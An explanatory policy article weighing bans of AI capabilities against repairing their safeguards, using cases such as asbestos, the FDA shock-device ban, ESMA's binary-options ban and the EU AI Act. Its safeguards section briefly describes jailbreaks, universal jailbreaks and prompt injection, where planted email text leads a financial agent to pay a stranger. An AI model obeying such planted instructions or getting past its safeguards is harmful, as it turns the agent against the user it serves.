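# When to ban an AI capability and when to repair its safeguards

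## What it means to ban an AI capability or repair its safeguards

An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding flaws in software or making payments. When a capability does harm, or seems likely to, the people in charge of it can ban it, or keep it and repair its safeguards, the measures that lower the harm. Legislators face this choice when they write laws about AI, AI companies when customers find a way to misuse a product, and banks when customers want software to pay their bills.

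If repairing the safeguards removes most of the harm and keeps the benefit, few people would prefer a ban. The argument for a ban therefore tends to rest on the claim that nobody can repair the safeguards well enough. Some of the evidence for or against that claim in a particular case comes from computer security, and some comes from older restrictions on different things, such as gambling and dangerous biological research.

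### Basic terms

A capability is something a system can do, whether or not anyone wants it to. For example, a consumer drone can fly over an airport even if its maker doesn't want it to.

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the harm from a capability while leaving it available. Many commercial drones come with a geofence, a virtual boundary where the pilot gets a warning and the drone hovers in place. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) lists geofences among the ways society already restricts tools that people might misuse. Few safeguards remove all the danger, and the expected harm that remains is called the residual risk.

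A ban is a rule that forbids building, releasing, using or giving access to a capability, with no general way to continue while complying. In 1988 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned lawn darts, a garden game, after what *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) describes as just a few deaths. Before the ban, sellers could comply with the law by putting a warning on the box, but afterwards they could not sell lawn darts even with a warning.

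A suspension is a ban that ends when a stated condition is met, as when a health inspector closes a restaurant until the kitchen passes. A repair keeps the capability but changes or adds safeguards after someone finds a weakness. A carmaker that recalls a model to replace faulty brakes is making a repair.

### From monitoring to a permanent ban

Between doing nothing and forbidding something for good there are several intermediate steps.

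| Response | What it requires | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Use continues while someone watches for trouble | Speed cameras | A developer logs requests and flags suspicious accounts |
| Limits | Use continues within fixed bounds | A daily cash-machine limit | A cap on what an AI system can spend |
| Licensing | Nobody starts without approval | A driving licence | A regulator reviews each advanced model before release |
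| Suspension | Everyone stops until a condition holds | A restaurant that fails inspection | A company halts development until it has adequate safeguards |
| Permanent ban | Everyone stops, with no condition for restarting | Lawn darts | A law against government "social scoring" of citizens |

The steps differ in who has to prove what. Monitoring allows a use unless somebody finds a problem with it, while licensing blocks it until the developer has shown that it is safe. If no developer can pass the licensing test, the requirement has the same effect as a ban.

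One bill can combine most of the options in the table. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their 2026 proposal to the US Congress, describes a permanent ban on "artificial superintelligence". The term covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules, and have that agency monitor the most advanced systems. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported in September that developers would then need federal approval before deployment, and that the bill was unlikely to pass.

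AI companies have written into their own policies that they will suspend work under certain conditions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has promised to halt development of any model above a critical level of hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office quotes similar pledges from Meta and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, but objects that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to fulfill its pledge.

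### Where a ban can apply

A ban on building stops developers from creating the capability. Under the scheme in *The Closing Window* (2026), governments would set a threshold on the computing power used to train a model, move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track chip production so that new chips went only to those centres. A ban on release allows a developer to build and study a system but not to offer it to others. A ban on use forbids a purpose but leaves the system on sale. The European Union's AI Act, for example, prohibits social scoring, though plenty of lawful software could do it. A ban on access shuts out particular people. A US order of 12 June 2026, for example, cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The restriction lasted until 30 June, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked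 Export Controls* (2026).

Bans earlier in the AI supply chain are easier to enforce but restrict more legitimate uses. Few companies make advanced chips, while very many people use chatbots, but a rule on chips affects cancer researchers as well as criminals. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, likewise call interventions further up the supply chain more blunt. Existing law mostly applies later in the chain. The survey in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that governments outside the leading AI powers mainly restrict uses, while international campaigners mainly want to restrict capabilities.

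### How safeguards work, and how people get past them

A model-level safeguard depends on an AI system judging correctly. Developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests, or they add a classifier, a separate AI system that screens what users send and what the model answers. Either way, the system must decide whether a request is harmful, and the wording often doesn't make that clear. Someone who asks for the best way to hack a particular network may be a thief or a professional hired by the network's owner to test it. Screening can also block harmless requests and allow harmful ones. Anderljung and Hazell reported in 2023 that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused to make a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat, yet a user could get a violent image by asking for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid. Classifiers have improved since then, but they still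 have to infer intent from text.

An external limit operates outside the AI system, so it holds whatever the system decides. For example, a bank might let a customer's AI agent, meaning an AI system that plans and carries out actions with little human involvement, spend at most 100 dollars a day. A fraudster who fools the agent completely still gets no more than 100 dollars a day. The worst case is easy to work out, which is rarely true of a model-level safeguard. But the cap is crude, because it blocks an honest purchase of 150 dollars and allows a fraudulent one of 90. External limits also only suit harms that somebody can measure and stop at a fixed point, which excludes harms like bad medical advice.

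A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks produce an answer to one narrow question, but a universal jailbreak is much more serious because it unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. A filter that fails on only one ordinary request in a million may still not stop an attacker, who searches for prompts that get through and needs only one. The essay *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, on the OECD's AI policy site, concludes that low average error rates are not enough and that safe behaviour has to hold for essentially every input.

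Prompt injection is text planted in something an AI agent reads, which the agent obeys as if its user had written it. The user is the victim. For example, someone asks an agent to sort their email, and a stranger has put instructions in one of the messages. The damage depends on what the agent can do. A chatbot that obeys planted text gives a bad answer, but an autonomous financial agent, which can pay, transfer, borrow or trade without a person approving each transaction, can send the stranger money.

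### Two possible mistakes

One mistake is to ban a capability when its safeguards could have been repaired. The harm is hard to see because it consists of things that never happen, such as a chemist finding a drug or a defender patching a flaw. Nearly every attempt to stop harmful uses of AI also hinders good ones, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They add that restricting academics' access to advanced models could leave society less able to examine those models, so a ban can also cut off some of the evidence about safety. Participants interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether fixed prohibitions on AI research are good policy, and one warned that "setting red lines too early could handicap beneficial development."

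The opposite mistake is to keep patching safeguards that nobody can fix. Each patch looks like progress, people come to rely on the product, and the harm happens anyway. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that prevention is more valuable when a harm is irreversible, like a physical injury or an election swung by a forgery, or when it is fast, like a cyberattack on a power grid that can be over before any court or regulator opens a case. When a harm is slow and reversible, trying the repair first is less risky.

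A needless ban is also harder to detect than a failed patch. People harmed by a failed patch complain, while a ban tends to stop the experiments that would show it was needless. A suspension avoids some of this problem if researchers can keep testing the capability while the public cannot use it.

### Four senses of "unrepairable"

People who call safeguards unrepairable can mean four different things, each of which needs its own evidence.

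The strongest evidence that no fix exists would be a mathematical proof that no safeguard of a given kind can work. A long record of independent attackers defeating every new version would be weaker evidence. One jailbreak shows very little, since the developer may fix it within a week. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* partly supports the claim that no fix exists, concluding that developers of current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will never cross a forbidden line. But failing to prove a system safe is different from proving that no safe version is possible, and the same essay calls for new designs that would make proof easier. Even if no safeguard within the model can work, an external limit still might.

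One reason to stop offering a capability is that fixes come too late. The evidence for this comes from comparing how long developers take to find a weakness, build a fix and get it to users with how long attackers take to exploit it. Incident logs and patch dates can supply both figures. If attackers need a day and developers need a month, the safeguard is down most of the time, however good each repair is. This supports a suspension better than a permanent ban, since the case for stopping weakens once repairs speed up.

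**The burden of the repair outweighs the value of the capability.** Showing this requires measuring both, including the legitimate requests that a filter refuses and the wages of human reviewers. Anderljung and Hazell doubted that developers could stop language models from writing "spear phishing" emails, fraudulent messages tailored to one victim, without interfering with ordinary use, because such a message can look just like marketing. But banning models from writing emails would interfere with ordinary use even more. A burdensome repair therefore justifies a ban only when the capability has little value of its own. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of DeepNude, an app that removed the clothes from photographs of people.

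**Nobody can make people apply the fix.** Evidence of this would include copies of a model that its developer no longer controls, suppliers in countries that ignore the rule, and counts of users who switch the safeguard off. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people could run on their own computers, had a safety filter that users could remove by deleting a few lines of code. But a government that cannot make people keep a filter may not be able to make them give up the model either, and displacement, the move of users or suppliers to places a ban does not reach, may undo much of the ban's effect. In this situation, a ban works better than a repair only if it applies at a point the government does control, such as the supply of chips. *The Closing Window* warns that governments could lose that control too.

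### Who favours bans and who favours repair

Many supporters of bans call them "red lines". The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, defines these as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances" and wants an international agreement on them by the end of 2026. It does not insist on a particular list, but participants in its workshops repeatedly raised six subjects, including weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and loss of human control.

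Supporters of red lines take arms control as their precedent. The treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines all treat some risks as categorically intolerable, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes, regardless of whether better management could reduce them. Supporters also want developers to carry the burden of proof, as in nuclear power, where an operator must show that a plant is safe before switching it on. Some of their red lines therefore require a near-perfect safeguard, and become bans only for developers who cannot supply one.

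Supporters of red lines admit that they are hard to draw. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and colleagues say a red line should be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere. They concede that a rule against "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on who is asking.

Other proposals focus on superintelligence. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported bills to ban it in the United States and the United Kingdom, and Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot". Others ask only for a suspension. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) calls on governments to limit recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself, "until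 it can be done safely".

The best-known statement of the case for repair is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They favour resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that no single failure is disastrous, and argue that drastic measures against superintelligence could make matters worse. They return to the subject in the Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, where they call attempts to keep AI capabilities out of most people's hands brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint. Stephen Downes quotes their further objections that extraordinary measures burden people who are not directly responsible, bypass the normal processes of government, and tend to restrict activity over harms that nobody has yet demonstrated.

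Researchers on this side also ask about marginal risk, the harm a capability adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. If a criminal can get the same help from a library or a search engine, banning the AI version prevents little harm. Marginal risk can change as models improve, so a finding that it is low should include a date.

Curl and Rozenshtein also lean towards repair. They recommend strengthening defences "where possible", but accept that restricting the capability is the only workable option for nuclear weapons, where no good defence exists. Anderljung and Hazell similarly think restrictions on AI capabilities will sometimes be right, when other measures fall short, the potential harm is high and a targeted intervention is possible.

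Supporters of resilience acknowledge that it needs action and money from far more people than a ban does, and that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in it. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose extraordinary measures, but they expect policymakers to be forced into them if this reluctance continues.

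## Legal tests that a ban must pass

Several laws older than today's AI systems let a regulator ban a product only after showing that milder measures would not be enough. They cover household goods, medical devices, chemicals and investments. Each requires the regulator to rule out particular repairs, though none uses the word "unrepairable". Courts have thrown out bans when the regulator had not done this or lacked the power to act.

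### Household goods and medical devices

Section 8 of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Act allows the Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban a product only if it finds that the product presents an unreasonable risk of injury and that "no feasible consumer product safety standard" would adequately protect the public from it. A safety standard is a rule about how a product must perform or what warnings it must carry, such as the maximum gap between the bars of a cot. The Commission must therefore consider the standards it could write as well as those already in force, and it cannot ban a product if a feasible stronger standard would adequately protect the public.

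A safety standard can be adequate even if some injuries still occur, so the Consumer Product Safety Commission cannot justify a ban on residual risk alone. It used section 8 of the Consumer Product Safety Act to ban lawn darts in 1988, after children kept getting hurt despite the warnings. A design standard would have been hard to write, because a dart heavy and pointed enough to stick in a lawn can also pierce a skull.

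Section 516 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to ban a medical device that presents "an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury". The only repair the section mentions is a change to the device's labelling, which includes instructions and warnings. If the FDA decides that new labelling would correct the risk, it must write to the manufacturer, describe the change and set a deadline, and it can ban the device only if the manufacturer misses the deadline. If new labelling would not help, the FDA can ban the device without this step. The section thus covers devices that are "unrepairable" in two of the four senses, because no fix exists or because nobody can make the manufacturer apply it.

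The FDA can also put a proposed ban into effect immediately, before the usual comments and hearings, if the danger to health is direct and substantial. But a court must overturn a final ban that lacks "substantial evidence on the record taken as a whole", so the agency has to document its evidence.

### Financial products in the European Union

Article 40 of the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (MiFIR; consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2025) lets the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national financial regulators, temporarily prohibit a product or practice across the EU. ESMA can do this if there is a significant concern about investor protection or a threat to markets, if existing EU rules do not address the threat, and if national regulators have not dealt with it adequately. The ban's harm to investors and markets must not be out of proportion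 to its benefits. The ban also must not create a risk of regulatory arbitrage, where firms move their business to a legal category the rule does not cover.

National regulators have a similar power, set out in ESMA's *Article 42 Product intervention by competent authorities*. Unlike Article 40, it lets them act only if better supervision or enforcement of the existing rules would not be a better answer. This condition matters because a safeguard can fail when nobody enforces it. If a law requires brokers to check whether customers understand a product, but no inspector visits the brokers, customers' losses don't show that the check is useless.

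Article 42 also requires a ban to be proportionate, taking into account the risks, the sophistication of the investors, and the effect on people who benefit from the product. The regulator must normally send ESMA and the other national regulators its evidence on every condition at least a month before acting. In an emergency, it can act on 24 hours' notice, but for no more than three months.

Both articles allow the regulator to ban a product before anyone has sold it or been harmed by it, but the regulator must still meet the other conditions.

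Under MiFIR, ESMA must review a ban at least every six months, and after two renewals it can renew the ban annually. A national regulator must revoke a ban when the conditions for it no longer hold. Both kinds of ban are therefore closer to suspensions than to permanent bans. The two American sections contain no review schedule. US export law has a related test, foreign availability, which depends on whether buyers could get a comparable item elsewhere.

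### The asbestos ban and the missing comparison

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent ten years on its rule against asbestos, a heat-resistant mineral fibre that causes lung cancer. A panel it appointed reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 the agency banned almost every product containing asbestos, in three stages. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting lives saved in the future, at a cost of 450 to 800 million dollars. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

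The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous, but they objected to the ban because the Toxic Substances Control Act then required the EPA to use "the least burdensome requirements" that would protect people adequately. They considered a ban the heaviest burden, because a manufacturer may be able to invest and comply with even a strict rule. The EPA therefore had to show that lighter measures, such as warning labels or limits on quantity, would not be enough.

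The EPA had compared only two situations, one with no further regulation under the Act and one with no asbestos manufacturing. It had not calculated how many lives a milder rule would save, or at what cost. It had also left out the protective equipment that workplaces could already install, which made the ban look more beneficial than it was.

The EPA chose a ban because it believed that no level of asbestos exposure was free of risk, so any milder rule would still allow some deaths. It also believed that no other agency could control asbestos from manufacture to disposal. The judges replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk. The EPA first had to decide how much risk was acceptable and then find the least burdensome way to reach that level. Under a law like this, a regulator could not ban an AI capability merely because its safeguards sometimes fail.

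The cost per life saved also varied widely between products. Across the whole rule, it was roughly 2 to 5 million dollars. But the ban on asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives for 128 to 227 million dollars, and the ban on roof shingles would have saved a third of a life for 23 to 34 million.

The EPA had also declined to study what people would use instead. The industry had produced credible evidence that asbestos-free replacement brakes could cause more road deaths in cars designed for asbestos brakes. Plastic pipe, the likeliest substitute for asbestos pipe, is made from vinyl chloride, which also causes cancer. The judges held that the EPA had to weigh evidence of this kind once the industry had produced it.

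The ruling required the EPA to compare a ban with milder rules, but not to prove that milder rules would achieve nothing. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the ban's expected benefit, and the manufacturers argued that stricter workplace controls could cut exposure by as much as 90 percent. Even so, the judges wrote that they would have been tempted to uphold this part of the ban if the manufacturers had disputed only the figures. A good repair would not necessarily have prevented a ban.

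The court upheld one part of the ban, allowing the EPA to prohibit products that had already gone out of production and uses that nobody had yet invented. The judges conceded that the agency couldn't really calculate the costs and benefits of banning an uninvented product, but they allowed it because the law covered future risks.

Law professor Rothschild (2024) writes that after the decision the EPA never again tried to use this power to ban a chemical, and that people long considered the law a dead letter. The main objection to a strict test of alternatives is that a regulator may stop trying to meet it if ten years of work on a known carcinogen was not enough.

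In 2016 Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act. It deleted the "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to decide, without considering cost, whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk. The agency must still consider cost and the availability of substitutes when it chooses a remedy, but it no longer has to rule out every milder option first. In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos still imported into the country, and gave some chlorine manufacturers up to twelve years to stop using it. Industry groups sued. The EPA announced in June 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, but decided the next month to keep it.

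### The shock device and the missing power

The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts treats people with severe mental disabilities. Some of them injure themselves so badly that they break bones or go blind. For some patients the center has used a device that gives a brief electric shock when they harm themselves or attack others.

The FDA banned the device for this purpose in *Banned Devices; Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior* (2020), finding that labelling could not correct the risk. It cited burns, tissue damage, depression and worsening of the original symptoms. It accepted that the shocks could interrupt the behaviour immediately but found the evidence of lasting improvement weak. The center replied that other treatments had already failed its patients.

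This device already had far more safeguards than most products. Before a patient could receive shocks, Massachusetts required several practitioners to certify the case, and peer review committees, human rights committees and a state court to approve it. By banning the device, the FDA implied that even this supervision did not make the risk acceptable.

No court ruled on whether the FDA was right about that. In *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021), the D.C. Circuit decided only whether the agency could ban a device for one use while leaving it legal for others. Practitioners also used shock devices to treat smoking, for example, which the ban still allowed. A separate section of the Act forbids the FDA to interfere with a practitioner's choice to use a "legally marketed device" for any condition. The majority reasoned that because the device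 was still legal for treating smoking, doctors could also use it for self-injury.

The FDA thought it strange that it could ban a device outright but could not ban only its dangerous use. The majority answered that a greater power does not always include a lesser one. Chief Judge Srinivasan dissented, calling a ban aimed at the dangerous uses "eminently reasonable" (quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals). Under the majority's view, the FDA could protect the center's patients only by banning the device for everyone.

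In December 2022 Congress amended Section 516 to allow a ban on "one or more intended uses", and a device banned for a use no longer counts as legally marketed for that use. The FDA proposed the shock ban again in 2024. According to the federal Administration for Community Living (ACL), newer information supported the agency's earlier conclusions, and the proposal still leaves out devices for purposes such as quitting smoking. The FDA estimated that around 50 people had a treatment plan that might include the device, RAPS reported. In May 2026, six years after the first ban, the FDA was still working on the second, though the evidence had hardly changed. Its agenda listed a final rule for that month, according to Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026).

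The same problem can arise with AI, because one model has many uses. If a regulator can only remove a whole product from the market, it may have to choose between banning too much and doing nothing.

### Binary options and contracts for difference

In 2018 ESMA used Article 40 on two risky products that online brokers sold to ordinary customers, and made a different decision on each.

A binary option is a bet on a yes-or-no event, such as whether the euro will be higher in five minutes. The customer receives a fixed payment or loses the stake. Under a contract for difference, or CFD, the customer receives or pays the change in an asset's price without owning the asset. Brokers offered CFDs with leverage, which lets customers take a much larger position than their deposit.

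ESMA banned the sale of binary options to retail clients from 2 July 2018 and restricted CFDs from 1 August, according to the financial regulation newsletter FIN. (2018). The CFD rules capped leverage, made brokers close losing positions before the deposit ran out, and stopped customers from losing more than they had in their accounts. Brokers also had to give a standard risk warning and could no longer offer incentives to trade.

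Losses alone do not explain why ESMA banned binary options but only restricted CFDs. When ESMA announced the measures in March 2018, it cited national studies in which 74 to 89 percent of retail accounts lost money on CFDs, with average losses of 1,600 to 29,000 euros per client. It also reported consistent losses on binary options.

The reasons lay in how each product caused the losses. Suppose a binary option pays 80 euros of profit on a 100-euro stake when the customer is right. If the customer is right half the time, the average result is 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 100, a loss of 10 euros per bet. The customer would have to be right about 56 percent of the time to break even. ESMA called this a structural expected negative return. It also pointed to a conflict of interest, since the broker usually takes the other side of the bet and gains when the customer loses. A warning label does not change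 the expected loss or the conflict of interest, and a smaller stake only slows the losses.

ESMA identified excessive leverage as the main problem with CFDs, and a regulator can cap leverage. Some brokers offered leverage of 500 to 1. At that level, a customer who deposits 1,000 euros holds a position worth 500,000 euros, and a price fall of 0.2 percent wipes out the deposit. If the broker also charges 0.01 percent of the position per trade, the fee is 50 euros, or 5 percent of the deposit. ESMA capped leverage on major currencies at 30 to 1, which reduces the loss from the same price fall to 60 euros and the fee to 3 euros. For cryptocurrencies, whose prices swing more, it set the cap at 2 to 1. These caps are external limits because they apply whatever the customer believes about the market.

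CFD customers can still lose money under these rules, but ESMA judged the product acceptable with its most dangerous feature under control. A binary option without its fixed payout, by contrast, would be a different product.

ESMA's measures lapsed in 2019 as national regulators replaced them with their own, which can be permanent, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Recommendations on MiFID II Product Intervention Amendments* (2020). Nearly all national regulators had used the measures by then, according to FIN.'s *ESMA reports on product intervention* (2020). ESMA also warned the European Commission about arbitrage between investment firms, which the rules covered, and fund managers. It wanted its temporary measures to last up to 18 months, which suggests that the original three-month cycle was too short for a regulator to gather evidence and decide.

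### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, as enacted in 2024, prohibits eight practices. They include social scoring, manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people, and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet. Lawmakers have since considered nudification tools, which alter photographs to make people appear nude.

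The European Parliament and the governments of the member states chose this list themselves, so regulators don't have to show in each case that safeguards would fail, as they would under MiFIR. A company accused of social scoring can't defend itself by proving that its scoring system is accurate and well supervised. This makes the rule quicker to enforce, but the evidence on whether safeguards could be repaired had to come before the law passed, and the Act's preamble gives only short reasons for each prohibition.

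The Act's rules on emotion recognition come closest to the older tests. Article 5 bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. In most other settings the Act permits such systems as "high-risk", subject to safeguards such as human oversight. The preamble justifies the ban on the grounds that the science is weak, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that workers and pupils have little power to refuse. Better science could remove the first problem, but a more accurate system would not make it easier for workers and pupils to refuse.

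The wording of some prohibitions shows how a banned use can be made lawful. Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. Police can still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts about a crime. So a police force can comply by adding evidence and human judgment.

The longest set of exceptions concerns police use of live facial recognition in public places. The Act allows it to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to locate suspects in serious crimes. A member state must first pass a law permitting it, and the police then need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours, and if they are refused,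 they must stop and delete the data. In practice this is licensing, similar to the approvals that Massachusetts required for the shock device. The legislators evidently thought these safeguards were enough for finding a kidnapped child but not for everyday policing.

Under Article 112 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission must assess every year whether the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 needs changing. This duty is weaker than the one MiFIR places on national regulators, who must revoke a ban when its conditions no longer hold. The Commission can only propose a change, and the ban stays until the Parliament and the member states' governments agree to amend the Act. A company that found a reliable safeguard for a prohibited practice would still have to wait for new legislation.

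### Defining the ban by its outcome or by a precursor

Legislators also have to decide what to forbid. They can ban the outcome they fear, such as AI that causes significant harm. Or they can ban something measurable that tends to come before the harm and that an inspector can check in advance, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power.

An outcome rule targets the harm itself, so a company can't escape it by redesigning a product unless the redesign removes the danger. This also means a developer can comply by repairing the product. But an outcome rule can be very hard to apply in time. One test in the Sanders and Casar bill is whether a model could disempower humanity, which a developer might not know until after building it. The ban on manipulation in Article 5 of the EU AI Act applies only if the manipulation has caused harm or is reasonably likely to, so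 lawyers can argue at length about whether a particular chatbot qualifies.

A precursor is easier to check, but it may be a poor proxy for the danger. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, although this triggers extra duties, not a ban. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that such thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. A developer with better methods can build a dangerous model below the threshold, and a harmless model may exceed it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) accepts that computing power is a crude measure but argues that it is useful as a first filter for deciding which models need closer examination. It does not recommend using computing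 power alone to decide what safeguards a model needs.

ESMA's binary options ban shows how a regulator can refine the definition of what it bans. ESMA first defined the banned product by its payout, which is stated in the contract, so it did not need to prove that a given customer would lose. This definition covered some products without the defects that had justified the ban. When ESMA renewed the ban in October 2018, it exempted options that could never pay back less than the customer had put in, and options lasting at least 90 days that came with an approved prospectus and left the broker with no stake in the outcome. Firms could then comply by removing the features that had caused the harm.

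Drafting a precursor ban this precisely requires knowing how the harm occurs. ESMA could calculate a binary option's expected loss from its terms, but nobody can yet calculate the expected harm from a general-purpose AI model using its size or the computing power used to train it. A threshold for AI would therefore need frequent revision, and someone would have to test models above and below it to check whether it was set correctly.

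## Decision models: when a ban costs less than a repair

The Fifth Circuit threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban partly because the agency had compared it only with doing nothing. It is more useful to compare a ban with a repair, and a short formula can do this using the cost of each and the harm each would leave.

### A formula for comparing a ban with a repair

Suppose a capability gives people a benefit B each year, but can also cause a serious incident that does harm H. Without safeguards, the chance of an incident in any year is q. Repaired safeguards lower the chance to p. They cost C a year, including the value of the legitimate uses they wrongly block. Expected harm is the chance of an incident multiplied by the harm it does, so the residual risk is pH, and a year with the repaired capability is worth:

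B − C − pH

A ban rarely stops everyone. Some people keep copies they already have, or buy from a country the ban does not reach. If a share s of the use survives in this way, with no safeguards, and enforcement costs E, a year under the ban is worth:

s(B − qH) − E

The repair leaves an expected harm of pH, and the ban leaves sqH, so the ban leaves less only if s is below p/q. If repaired safeguards prevent four in five incidents, p/q is 20 percent, and the ban leaves more expected harm than the repair if more than 20 percent of use escapes it. If they prevent 99 in 100, the ban has to stop more than 99 percent of use to do better than the repair.

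The numbers in this example are hypothetical. B is $100 million, C is $10 million and E is $5 million. The yearly chance of an incident is 2 percent with repaired safeguards (p) and 10 percent with none (q).

| Harm of an incident (H) | Use that survives a ban (s) | No safeguards | Repair | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0 | 70 | −5 |
| 10,000 | 10% | −900 | −110 | −95 |
| 10,000 | 30% | −900 | −110 | −275 |

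When an incident would cause a loss of 1,000, repair is clearly better, because the residual risk is only 20 a year. At 10,000, the residual risk is 200, which exceeds the whole benefit, and the loss from a ban is slightly smaller than the loss from repair. But if 30 percent of use continues despite the ban, the ban leads to a far larger loss than repair. A ban does not make the capability disappear, so showing that a repaired capability does more harm than good is not enough to justify banning it.

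In the middle row, the ban is the better option only while s stays below about 12 percent, even though p/q is 20 percent. Above that level, the ban doesn't reduce harm enough to make up for the lost benefit.

Slow repairs strengthen the case for a ban. Suppose the chance of an incident is 2 percent a year while the safeguards work and 10 percent while they are broken. If attackers keep them broken a quarter of the time, the average is 4 percent. With s at 10 percent, the ban is then better than the repair once H passes about 2,800, instead of 8,500.

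The formula also assumes that nobody abandons the repaired version for one without safeguards, but a repair that annoys people can push them to switch, as a ban can. If 5 percent of users switched, the average chance of an incident would rise from 2 to 2.4 percent.

### Who escapes the ban

Using a single value for s assumes that people who evade a ban are typical users, but they may be the most dangerous ones. If 10 percent of the benefit but 30 percent of the harm remained, the ban in the middle row would be worth −295 instead of −95.

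*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer's decision whether to release a powerful AI model. Those affected include defenders, such as the many independent maintainers of software, and sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals. In the paper's starting example, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model and defenders take about 1.43 years, so withholding gives these attackers a lead of four to five months. It still keeps the model from opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get such a model.

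Commey compares keeping the model under the developer's control with three kinds of release. One gives selected defenders access before the public. The other two immediately publish the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, either with safeguards or with almost none. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent and keeping control in 18.3 percent. Skilled users can remove the safeguards, but the safeguards still deter casual misuse.

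These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. Control won 7.7 percent of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3 percent with wider ones. The relationship with opportunistic misuse is more informative, since control won 2.5 percent of the quarter of cases with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2 percent of the quarter with the most.

A head start can also be nearly worthless. If defenders take two years on average to deploy a protection and attackers take three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start has only an 11 percent chance of working, and a longer one would barely improve that chance.

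### The cost of enforcing a ban

Economists often prefer taxing a harmful activity to banning it, because people who value the activity highly can pay and continue. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argue in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* that bans and fixed limits can still be better because violations are easier to discover. If a law forbids selling alcohol on Sundays, anyone walking past can see that a shop is breaking it. If the government taxes Sunday sales instead, an inspector has to study the accounts, and the shop can record Sunday's sales as Saturday's.

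Suppose catching an offender is worth 10 to an inspector, and proving a case costs 6. Discovering an unpaid tax costs another 8, while discovering a breach of the ban costs almost nothing. The inspector gains about 4 by enforcing the ban but would lose 4 by enforcing the tax, so nobody enforces the tax. However, the ban also closes businesses that do more good than harm. In the model, the tax is better whenever inspectors have enough reason to enforce it.

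Like the tax, many safeguards are harder to check than a ban. A regulator can easily see that a company is selling a forbidden AI product, but needs experts and tests to find out whether a permitted product's safeguards work. The ban loses this advantage when people run a model on their own computers, where inspectors can't see it.

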